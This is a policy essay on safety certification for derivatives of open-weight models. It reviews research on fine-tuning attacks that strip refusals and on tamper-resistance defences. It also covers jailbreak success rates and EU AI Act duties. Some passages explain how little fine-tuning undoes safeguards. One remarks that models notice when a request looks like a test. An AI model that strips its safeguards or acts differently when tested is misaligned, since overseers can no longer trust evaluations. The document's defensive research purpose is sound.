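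Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is best. Changing the judge brings further problems. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Simple changes to an answer's formatting, phrasing or length could affect the verdict.

### One recipe, five different models

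*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study by Kathleen Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council, provides the most direct evidence on how noise affects tests of derivatives. Fraser's team trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. A further experiment brought the total to 150 models.

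The researchers gave each model the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test with 44 categories of risk. An AI judge decided whether each answer gave substantial help. The researchers ran the test at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next fragment of text. At 0.7, a common setting, it sometimes picks others.

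Five initial tests of the same file at a temperature of 0.7 gave varying results, and the variation was generally greater for fine-tuned models than for their roots. One fine-tuned Llama criticised a user for requesting abuse of Asian students in one run but wrote the abuse in another.

Changing the training seed added more variation. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. This was the largest gap in the study, and some of it was probably due to chance in testing. With 440 requests, chance alone could spread the scores of five equally safe models over as much as five percentage points. Using 4,000 requests would reduce the spread due to chance to about a third, but it would not remove real differences between the models.

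Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average but made no clear difference to Mistral. When the researchers replaced the human-written answers in the training data with Llama's own answers to the same questions, fine-tuning reduced safety far less. The loss of safety therefore seems to come mainly from new content or style in the data rather than from the training process itself.

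Refusal rates also did not measure how harmful the answers were. Fraser and colleagues used Google's Perspective tool to score the toxicity of the hate-speech answers that models gave instead of refusing. Mistral's answers became more toxic after fine-tuning on Dolly. Llama's changed much less, although it refused fewer requests. OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer requests after fine-tuning, possibly because OpenAI adds its own safeguards, but some of the answers it gave were more toxic than before.

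There are two reasons not to apply the nine-point gap directly to D. First, the tested models complied with most requests, and random variation is usually smaller, in percentage points, when the compliance rate is near 2%. Second, Fraser and colleagues describe the two open models as trained to follow instructions, but they link to the pretrained versions. If they used those files, the study is better evidence of noise in testing than of the loss of safety training.

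If a safety standard set the limit at 78%, one of the two Llama models would have passed and the other failed, so a certifier can't approve a training recipe after testing only one model made with it. The approval has to apply to one exact file, which a hash can identify. The tester also has to run that file several times, at the settings people will use.

Other work supports repeated testing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer gives the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts, and that verdicts changed more often at high temperatures. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested the same set-up twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%. Each test used only ten prompts, so the difference was two answers.

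### When the choice of test decides the result

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a larger follow-up by three of the same Canadian researchers and Krishnapriya Vishnubhotla, used 1,840 harmful questions from four collections. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than its root on one collection and less safe on another, so whether the derivative passed would have depended on which questions the tester picked.

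The judges also differed in that one measured whether the model had complied and the other whether the answer was harmful. For the smallest Llama model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions as training continued. The follow-up reversed one of the earlier findings. In the 2025 study, further training kept harmfulness level or raised it, but in the 2026 study, safety generally fell early in training and then recovered. The studies used different data and different main judges, so each finding could be correct for the case it studied.

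Some apparent safety failures were incoherent answers. Qwen3-4B's harmful rate rose from 27% to 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions. When the researchers looked at answers from one model trained this way, most were single letters, and the judge had called many of them unsafe. They recommend measuring coherence alongside safety. A certifier could count unreadable answers separately, since a model that can only reply "C" is useless to a health app but isn't dangerous in the same way as one that explains how to make a poison.

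### Where the comparison with seed breaks down

A seed sampler draws from the lot that farmers will sow, so the share of off-types in the plot estimates the share in their fields. Nobody samples harmful requests from real use this way. Contractors wrote the prompts for *AILuminate*, because recording what unsuspecting users ask would violate their privacy. A rate of 2% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that D would answer 2% of the harmful requests patients send. The comparison with A is more reliable, because both models face the same requests, but it could still miss a weakness in a subject the test leaves out.

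The requests aren't independent either. Suppose the 4,000 consist of 400 scenarios, each worded in ten ways. If verdicts within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 730 independent requests:

4,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 727

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the general point that more trials reduce sampling error but don't correct unrepresentative prompts, a biased judge or a false assumption of independence.

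Unlike plants, models also face attackers. Someone who wants a harmful answer will keep rewording the request until one version works, so the average result on a fixed list of prompts can make a model look much safer than it is. In a pilot study described in *AILuminate*, software adapted its prompts to the model it was attacking, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" for ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

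A count of failures also gives a crude insult the same weight as instructions for a nerve agent. A tester could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but would then have fewer requests to test each one. Dividing 4,000 requests among 11 categories leaves about 364 for each, and finding no failures in 364 requests shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.8%. If each category's test also has a 5% chance of failing a good derivative, 43% of good derivatives will fail at least one test.

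*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many trials a safety test needs based on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Ruling out a harm rate of one in 100 then takes 915 trials without a failure. Ruling out one in 1,000 takes 9,204, and one in 10,000 takes 92,097. Running 92,097 trials is beyond current practice, yet even a harm rate of one in 10,000 might be too high for the gravest harms.

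Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. The written reasoning of some advanced models includes remarks that a request looks like a test. With a small derivative like D, the more likely problem is that its maker trained it on the published questions. *AILuminate* keeps its official questions private for this reason. Questions are easier to keep private when testing open-weight models, because a certifier can run the models on its own computers without showing the maker the questions.

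The *AILuminate* rules also require a developer who changes a tested system, even by adding new opening instructions, to present the changed system as untested. B, C and D therefore all count as untested, whatever grade A received.

### Which derivatives to test first

Sending 4,000 requests to each of the 750,495 derivatives that Wei and colleagues traced would produce three billion answers to judge. A first test of 200 requests would cut this to 150 million. The 4n rule gives that test length for A's rate of 2%, or one in 50, and the binomial formula gives a reject number of eight. A derivative whose rate had risen to 10% would pass only about once in 2,000 attempts, but one whose rate had doubled to 4% would pass 45% of the time. The short test would catch the sudden collapses that researchers have seen after some fine-tunes, and a certifier could keep the full test for models where a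 smaller loss matters.

The models given a full test would include the most downloaded ones and those that other people build on. A model with few users of its own could still deserve a full test if it had a thousand descendants. Canada's seed authority concentrates its control plots on basic seed for a similar reason.

The way a model was changed can also help decide which derivatives to test first. In Kadadekar's experiments, most of the dangerous compressed copies came from two four-bit methods, so copies made with those methods should be tested before eight-bit ones. All four coding models in Han and Takahashi's audit had become less safe, which is a reason to test coding models early, though four is a small sample.

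A derivative is worth testing even if it has had only a small amount of additional training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples removed most of Llama's refusals, even after extra training had taught it to refuse every harmful request in their test.

Where makers publish their training data, a tester could start with the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed a score that predicts how much each training example will weaken safety. When they split the Dolly dataset into five groups by this score and trained a model on each, harmful compliance fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. At a low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, even the model trained on the riskiest group had a harmful compliance rate of only 14%. But few derivatives come with enough documentation for anyone to calculate such a score.

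Any of these priorities could be wrong, so a certifier should also test some derivatives at random. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly chosen derivatives all pass, the share that would fail the same test is probably below 1%. A random sample of uploads estimates what share of derivatives are unsafe, while a sample weighted by downloads comes closer to showing how often people use an unsafe one.

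## Can safety be built to last through later fine-tuning?

A developer could test whether a model's safeguards last by fine-tuning copies of it before release. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two standards for such a test. The easier one is that ordinary users should not remove a safeguard by accident, and the harder one is that nobody should be able to remove it on purpose.

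The stability test for seed is closer to the easier standard, because growers want to keep the variety as it is. The makers of B, C and D meant no harm either. But most research on durable safeguards uses the harder standard, so a protection that fails in those experiments might still be useful in this family.

Researchers have tried four main approaches. The original model's developer can apply two of them alone, before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by training the model to resist later changes. The other two, gentler fine-tuning methods and patches, require later developers to cooperate.

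### Leaving dangerous material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. Their software searched each document for specialist terms. About 92% of documents passed and went straight into the training data, and the rest were flagged. A stricter version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier, in the last stage of training only, to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, which cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The milder filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

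The researchers tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of specialist biology used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not decline, although Casper and colleagues point out that the filter also discarded many harmless documents.

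O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining.

A second experiment is closer to what B's maker did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. This was a small stability test of the easier kind. The models also had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size, so the result may not carry over to a model that people would build on.

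The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would not deter a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that getting good training data may be the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and that material is fairly harmless. It is unclear how much dangerous text an attacker would need. The researchers tested their own defence, in four runs at a single learning rate, and they acknowledge that other attacks might work better.

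### Missing knowledge and trained refusals

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so later training can undo a refusal without teaching the model anything new. But if a fact was filtered out of the training data and the model never learned it, later training on unrelated text, such as recipes or contracts, can't teach it. This is probably why filtering lasts longer than refusal training.

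Qi and colleagues use the same reasoning to check whether a method has removed knowledge from a model. If fine-tuning on unrelated data restores an ability, the model still had the underlying knowledge.

Filtering is much less useful where the unwanted behaviour needs no special knowledge. A model can insult someone or agree to help with a crime without knowing rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. For model A, filtering might give lasting protection against a few technical dangers, but not against most of the requests in a refusal test.

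Filtering can also fail on technical subjects. Casper and colleagues report that one version was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that filtering narrow scientific topics has worked less well than filtering whole fields. It is also unclear how to remove knowledge of hacking without removing knowledge of how to defend against it. The firm that made B might raise a similar objection, since some of the biology that a filter removes could be useful in medicine.

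Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents used together.

How much this matters depends on how much the model helps. A person who can find the right paper may be able to read it unaided. Human experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, so a model with no background in a subject might be a poor research assistant even with web access. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

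O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Training a model to resist change

Instead of removing knowledge from the data, a developer can rehearse attacks on a finished model and adjust its weights so that they work less well. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version of this TAR. They first scramble the model's internal representations of a dangerous subject. Then, in each of 750 rounds, they simulate short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and adjust the original weights to reduce

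λ₁ × average of D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × U(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights before an attack and attack(θ) for the weights after it. D measures how far the attack restored the dangerous knowledge, and U measures the damage to ordinary performance. The λ values set the balance between D and U.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B and ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the protected model. Before TAR, the model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing earns 25%. With TAR, it scored 28% before the attacks and an average of 35% after them. With four earlier methods, the score returned to between 61% and 66%. TAR also reduced accuracy in other subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across versions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

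The results also varied widely around the 35% average, which matters because someone who wants the knowledge back needs only one attack that works. Eighteen of the attacks left the biology score at 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%, and the best reached 68%.

TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, a Llama model trained with TAR to keep refusing harmful requests complied with 64% of them on average, compared with 73% for the ordinary Llama model. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

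Many other designs exist. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides 15 of them into two groups. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the model learn it, but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

### When other researchers repeated the tests

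Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an anchoring defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal states for harmful material towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training data and repeated each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

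They found the same problem with TAR. They repeated three attacks that its developers had used to test it, running each five times. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded. In the repeats, each attack raised the biology score above 60% at least once. Other ordinary changes to the training software or settings made the attacks succeed more reliably.

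The test format also affected the results. An early TAR model scored close to chance on the standard biology test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A newer version, tested at the developers' request, fixed this weakness but was overcautious about harmless biology questions.

Both defences also failed the test of whether the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Training on harmless biology text, which TAR's developers had used to preserve ordinary knowledge, restored much of the TAR model's dangerous biology knowledge. These failures are more relevant to B than the deliberate attacks are, because a well-meaning maker could cause them by accident.

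In an earlier version of their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), TAR's developers fine-tuned protected models on economics texts and concluded that people could still adapt the models to harmless subjects. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one in Qi and colleagues' biology test, and their subject was less closely related.

Qi and colleagues describe TAR as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the final paper by TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, claims only "hundreds of steps". It also acknowledges that protection varies with the fine-tuning method and learning rate. RepNoise's developers had warned from the start that high learning rates could defeat it. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers can patch particular weaknesses as testers find them. Patching is reasonable for a model still in development, but it doesn't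 help copies that people have already downloaded.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models, then fine-tuned each protected model on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

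A few results were better for the defences. One defence, VAA, kept the model Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr was already much less capable at release, scoring 43% on a set of general tests compared with 66% for the unprotected model, and it ended at 38%. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while general ability fell from 46% to 26%, about the score expected from guessing, so the model would have been of little use to an attacker.

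Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once. They also used only harmful data, so their results don't show how the six defences would hold up when someone fine-tunes a model on medical questions. For deliberate attacks, their findings agree with Casper and colleagues' review. Developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but when outsiders test protections added after pretraining, the best last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

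### Fine-tuning methods that protect safety

Someone who fine-tunes a model and wants to keep its refusals has an easier task than a developer who must guard against every possible user. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) applies methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones, and treats safety as the old task.

Their most reliable method is called DER. Before fine-tuning, the maker selects some harmful requests with suitable refusals and records the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next fragment of text. During fine-tuning, the software reduces

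task error + λ × average of (current scores − recorded scores)²

The second term penalises the model for drifting from its original answers to those requests. Another method, learning without forgetting (LwF), needs no safety examples and keeps the model's final internal states on the new task's data close to those of the original model. A third method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates which weights matter most for safety and penalises changes to them.

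Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. The table shows harmful compliance and task accuracy afterwards.

| Method | Harmful compliance after maths | Maths accuracy | Harmful compliance after coding | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
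| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER prevented almost all of the safety loss but lowered task accuracy by two or three points. It needed few safety examples (250 for the maths task). When the researchers made a tenth of the training data harmful, DER still held harmful compliance to 2.3%, or 3.5% with only 50 safety examples. LwF did about as well with a tenth of the data harmful, but its harmful compliance reached 56% when a fifth was harmful.

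DER's larger drawback was unnecessary refusal. After the maths training in which a tenth of the data was harmful, the DER model refused 14% of harmless requests that sounded risky, compared with 3% for LwF and 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. That rate might be hard to accept in a health app, because many reasonable medical questions sound risky.

These figures may overstate what B's maker could achieve. Alssum and colleagues safety-trained a pretrained model themselves, using 10,000 examples, so they had the original safety data. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers and can require a protective method. The maker of an open-weight derivative has to choose one voluntarily, and usually lacks the root developer's data. LwF doesn't need that data, only the root model and the new training examples. A's developer could also publish a few hundred safety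 examples for use with DER.

There is some evidence that this kind of protection can last for several generations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a similar method, and their Llama model was still safer than its root after three fine-tunes. But they applied the protection during every fine-tune. If C's maker had left it out, the protection B's maker added might not have lasted.

### Patches added afterwards

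A safety patch puts refusals back after fine-tuning has weakened them. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, make one patch for each root model and reuse it on different fine-tunes. They start with a safe model and a copy whose safety they have deliberately weakened. They train an adapter that makes the weakened copy respond to harmful requests as the safe model does, then keep only the parts in layers that react more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. In each of these layers, the patched weights are

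W_patched = W_derivative + αP

P is the patch for that layer and never changes. For each new derivative, brief training on a few examples adjusts only α, a single number per layer that sets the patch's strength.

The researchers tested patches for five models, each fine-tuned separately on four tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. Average harmful compliance was 32.2% before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% with the patch. The benefit ranged from 4 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to 22 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

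Average task accuracy hardly changed, rising from 90.06% to 90.12%, and one unusual gain of almost six points accounts for the increase. In the other 19 cases, accuracy fell by an average of a quarter of a point, still a small loss. But accuracy at sorting articles is weak evidence of how a patched model would behave as an assistant, and Wang, Kou and colleagues say developers should check for excessive refusals.

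The size of the safety gain is also uncertain. Before patching, the main AI judge classed about 43% of the answers from fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B as harmful. A second judge, scoring a sample from the same tests, found only 80 harmful answers in 2,400 (3%) before patching and 11 after. Both judges rated the patched models safer, but the main judge's rate of harmful answers for the unpatched models was more than ten times the second judge's.

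Patches need less cooperation than protective fine-tuning. The health app's developers could patch D themselves, even if everyone before them had ignored safety, and they have the strongest reason to do it. However, a patch made for A works only on models with a compatible design, so it might not fit C or D if the hobbyist spliced in layers from X. Wang, Kou and colleagues tested fine-tunes but not merges. A patch also can't protect against people who don't want it, because they can leave it out.

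### What a stability test could establish

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should make narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of fine-tuning a model had withstood, with how much data and at what settings.

For deliberate attacks, Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability as training continues, and putting an unprotected model through the same training to see how much harm it would have done without the protection. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks for such tests, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless data with a little harmful data mixed in, and direct changes to a model's internal states. Few developers run such tests before release. As of March 2026, gpt-oss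 was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning beforehand.

A test for accidental loss would need many ordinary fine-tunes instead of a few determined attacks. Suppose A's developer fine-tuned it in 60 different ways, on medicine, law, code and so on, and every copy kept its harmful compliance rate within an agreed limit. By the rule of three, the share of similar fine-tunes that would break the limit is probably below 5%. The developer would have to vary the settings and random seeds as well as the subjects, since Qi and colleagues' repeated runs show that a single success can be misleading. Even a thorough test would cover only fine-tunes of A, so it could not predict the result of merging B with X, a model that A's developer may never have heard of.

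## What would certification of model derivatives look like, and who would escape it?

No published proposal appears to apply seed certification to AI models. The scheme below is invented for the sake of argument, and it takes models A to D through roughly the same steps as a wheat variety.

AI certification in general is at an early stage. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) contrasts AI with ordinary software, where reviewers can read every block of code. Nobody writes a model's rules by hand, so reviewers have nothing comparable to read. A seed-style scheme partly avoids this problem because a tester can count harmful answers without understanding the weights, just as a seed inspector can count off-type plants without understanding wheat genetics.

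### Listing A as a root

The developer of model A applies to an authority, perhaps a national AI safety institute whose labels other countries recognise. The authority stores a reference copy of A and publishes its hash. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand of them would fit on one large hard drive.

The entry also needs a stated safety standard. Suppose the authority's testers confirm that A answers 2% of a private set of harmful requests, and the authority sets the limit for A's derivatives at 3%. The authority records the settings, the opening instructions and the judge, since each can change the result. The developer becomes A's maintainer and must report flaws and publish some safety examples that later makers can train on.

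A's developer would also submit a stability test showing how well A's refusals held up after a range of ordinary fine-tunes. Seed authorities refuse to register an unstable variety. A model authority could be more lenient, because it would test every derivative anyway, but it should publish the stability results so that makers can choose a root whose refusals hold up well.

The authority also needs a ceiling on the share of harmful requests that a root model may answer. Otherwise a developer could list a model that answers 60% of them, and its derivatives could earn labels by being no worse. The right ceiling would depend on how hard the test's requests are.

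### Testing B

The medical software firm submits B and names A as its parent. The authority confirms the link by comparing the weights, and a laboratory then gives A and B the same 4,000 requests. A's result helps show whether the test has changed. If A answers 4% of the requests instead of 2%, the questions or the judge have probably become harsher, and the laboratory shouldn't hold B to the old limit.

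If B passes, it gets a first-generation label listing its hash, parent, harmful compliance rate, the settings, the date and the laboratory. If it fails, the firm can repair it, for example by retraining with refusals mixed into the medical data, and apply again.

Makers could apply repeatedly until a model that exceeds the limit passes. For a limit of 3% and 4,000 requests, the seed formula gives a reject number of 139. A model with a true rate of 3.5% would pass about 45% of the time, so a maker who submitted three slightly different versions would have more than an 80% chance of getting at least one certified. The authority should therefore keep a record of failed applications and use a longer test for resubmissions.

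### Refusing C, or starting again

C is a merge of B and X, and nobody has listed X. When a breeder crosses two wheat varieties, the offspring is a candidate for a new variety, not a later generation of either parent, and has to pass its own trials. The authority could treat C the same way, by refusing to label it a second generation of A but letting the hobbyist apply to list it as a new root.

C's entry should still name both parents, B and X. Cisco counts merging as derivation in the definition behind its provenance kit, and a flaw in either parent would be a reason to retest C. A merge of two fine-tunes of A would be simpler, because the authority could label it as a second generation and test it against A.

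Makers could also get around the limit by listing a derivative as a new root. If B had failed by answering 10% of harmful requests, its maker might apply to list it as a root with its own, looser limit. The ceiling for roots would prevent this only if it were reasonably strict.

The hobbyist may not want to apply, since a root's maintainer takes on lasting duties and C was a free-time project. C would then have no label, which would mean only that nobody had tested it under the scheme, not that it was dangerous.

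### Retesting D

D is C with its weights rounded to four bits. It has a different hash, so C's label would not cover it even though D's maker did no further training. If C is a listed root, D is its first generation, and the laboratory tests the two side by side. If C is unlisted, the company behind the health app could apply to list D as a root.

A signed record of the kind Sharif proposes would help confirm that D came from C, but it could not replace the test, because some four-bit copies no longer refuse most of the requests that the original models refused. Five- to eight-bit GGUF copies changed little in Kadadekar's tests, so 200 requests might be enough for those, and the authority could keep the full 4,000 for four-bit copies.

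In a longer chain of fine-tunes, the limit should always be measured against the root model. If the authority let each model be up to one and a half times as bad as its immediate parent, a rate of 2% could rise to 3%, 4.5% and then 6.75% in three steps, and every model would have passed.

The generation number matters less for a model than for a bag of seed, because models have no typical loss of safety properties per generation. A buyer would mainly use it to see how many developers had changed the model since the root model.

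### Who tests, and who pays

Running the requests takes little compute. If each of the 4,000 answers is about 500 tokens long, D produces 2 million tokens. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a fifteenth of the compute for a small fine-tune like the one worked out below. Judging the answers and having people check the judge would cost more.

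Applicants could pay a fee, as seed growers commonly do, but they should not choose the laboratory. A laboratory that depends on makers for business has a reason to be lenient, so the authority should assign one. In D's case the natural applicant is the company behind the health app, which earns money from the model and will get the complaints if it fails. Charging hobbyists would discourage them from applying, so the platform or the state might need to pay for testing a popular free model.

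Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign models to safety tiers, and the same options apply to labels. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast, but nobody checks the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which has authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies models against published criteria.

### When a labelled model fails later

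Each year the authority could retest the most popular labelled models and a random sample of the others, using new requests. A model exactly at the limit would fail about one test in 20 by chance. After a single failure, the authority should therefore run a second, larger test before withdrawing the label.

The response would depend on the cause. If the hash on the label doesn't match the file, someone has attached the label to a different model, and the platform can remove it immediately. If testers find a new weakness in B alone, the authority withdraws B's label and warns the makers of anything built on B. If A shares the weakness, the authority has to correct A's entry and retest A's labelled descendants, starting with the most downloaded.

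None of this removes copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The authority could publish the hashes of models that have lost their labels, and software that runs models could check the list before loading one, much as web browsers can check for revoked security certificates. The health app's developers would get the warning if they used such software, but someone running D on a laptop with no internet connection would not.

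### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

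B falls far short of this. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. If the firm fine-tuned 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, it used

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

Suppose training A took 10²⁴ operations, which corresponds to about 24 trillion tokens. The threshold is a third of that compute, or 3.3 × 10²³ operations, about 800,000 times what the firm used. The firm would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens to reach it.

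If the firm does not know A's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if A is officially classed as a model with systemic risk. The compute used to train B is about 80,000 times smaller than the lower threshold. Merging and quantisation need little or no training, so C and D would fall even further below it.

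The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in systemic risk. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today, but expects more to meet it as people use more computation to modify models. The criterion is sensible for capabilities, which generally take a lot of training to improve, but it works badly for refusals, which Guo and colleagues largely removed with 100 harmless examples.

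The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that someone who stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had significantly changed that risk. The guidelines give no example of this. The argument would be harder to make for a smaller model such as A, which was trained with well under 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

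### What a provider would owe

A modifier who crosses the threshold would not necessarily have to test the model for safety. Modifiers who become providers have to document only the modification and the data used for it. The heavier duties, which include notifying the Commission and continuously assessing and reducing systemic risk, apply only if the original model was a model with systemic risk.

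Models under a free and open-source licence are also partly exempt, provided they carry no systemic risk and their makers do not charge for them. Their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but they do not have to draw up the technical documentation, which would have contained the evaluation results.

Many popular models could meet the licence condition. Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models. A licence that requires large companies to seek separate permission would not qualify, but the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not allow a licence to restrict fields of use. A developer could therefore forbid weapons work and keep the EU exemption, but the Initiative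 would not approve the licence.

The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free ones. A hobbyist who uploads C may therefore be outside it altogether. If A has a qualifying licence, the EU's rules for general-purpose models would not oblige any of the four makers to give the result of a refusal test to whoever runs the health app.

For the most capable models, EU rules allow a limited form of inheritance. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the duties on systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent experts evaluate a model unless it is already proven comparably safe, or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. *Overview of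 the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes a similar exception to the requirement to publish summaries, for models that are "similarly safe or safer". A developer who knows exactly how two of its own models differ may be able to justify such an exception, but the results for other people's fine-tunes give little reason to extend it to them.

### Changes since July 2025

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes, none of which alters the one-third criterion or removes the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so if the health app counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, its maker's duties under those rules would begin on 2 August 2028.

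Enforcement has also begun. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers apply to providers, so they affect A's developer much more than the people who altered A.

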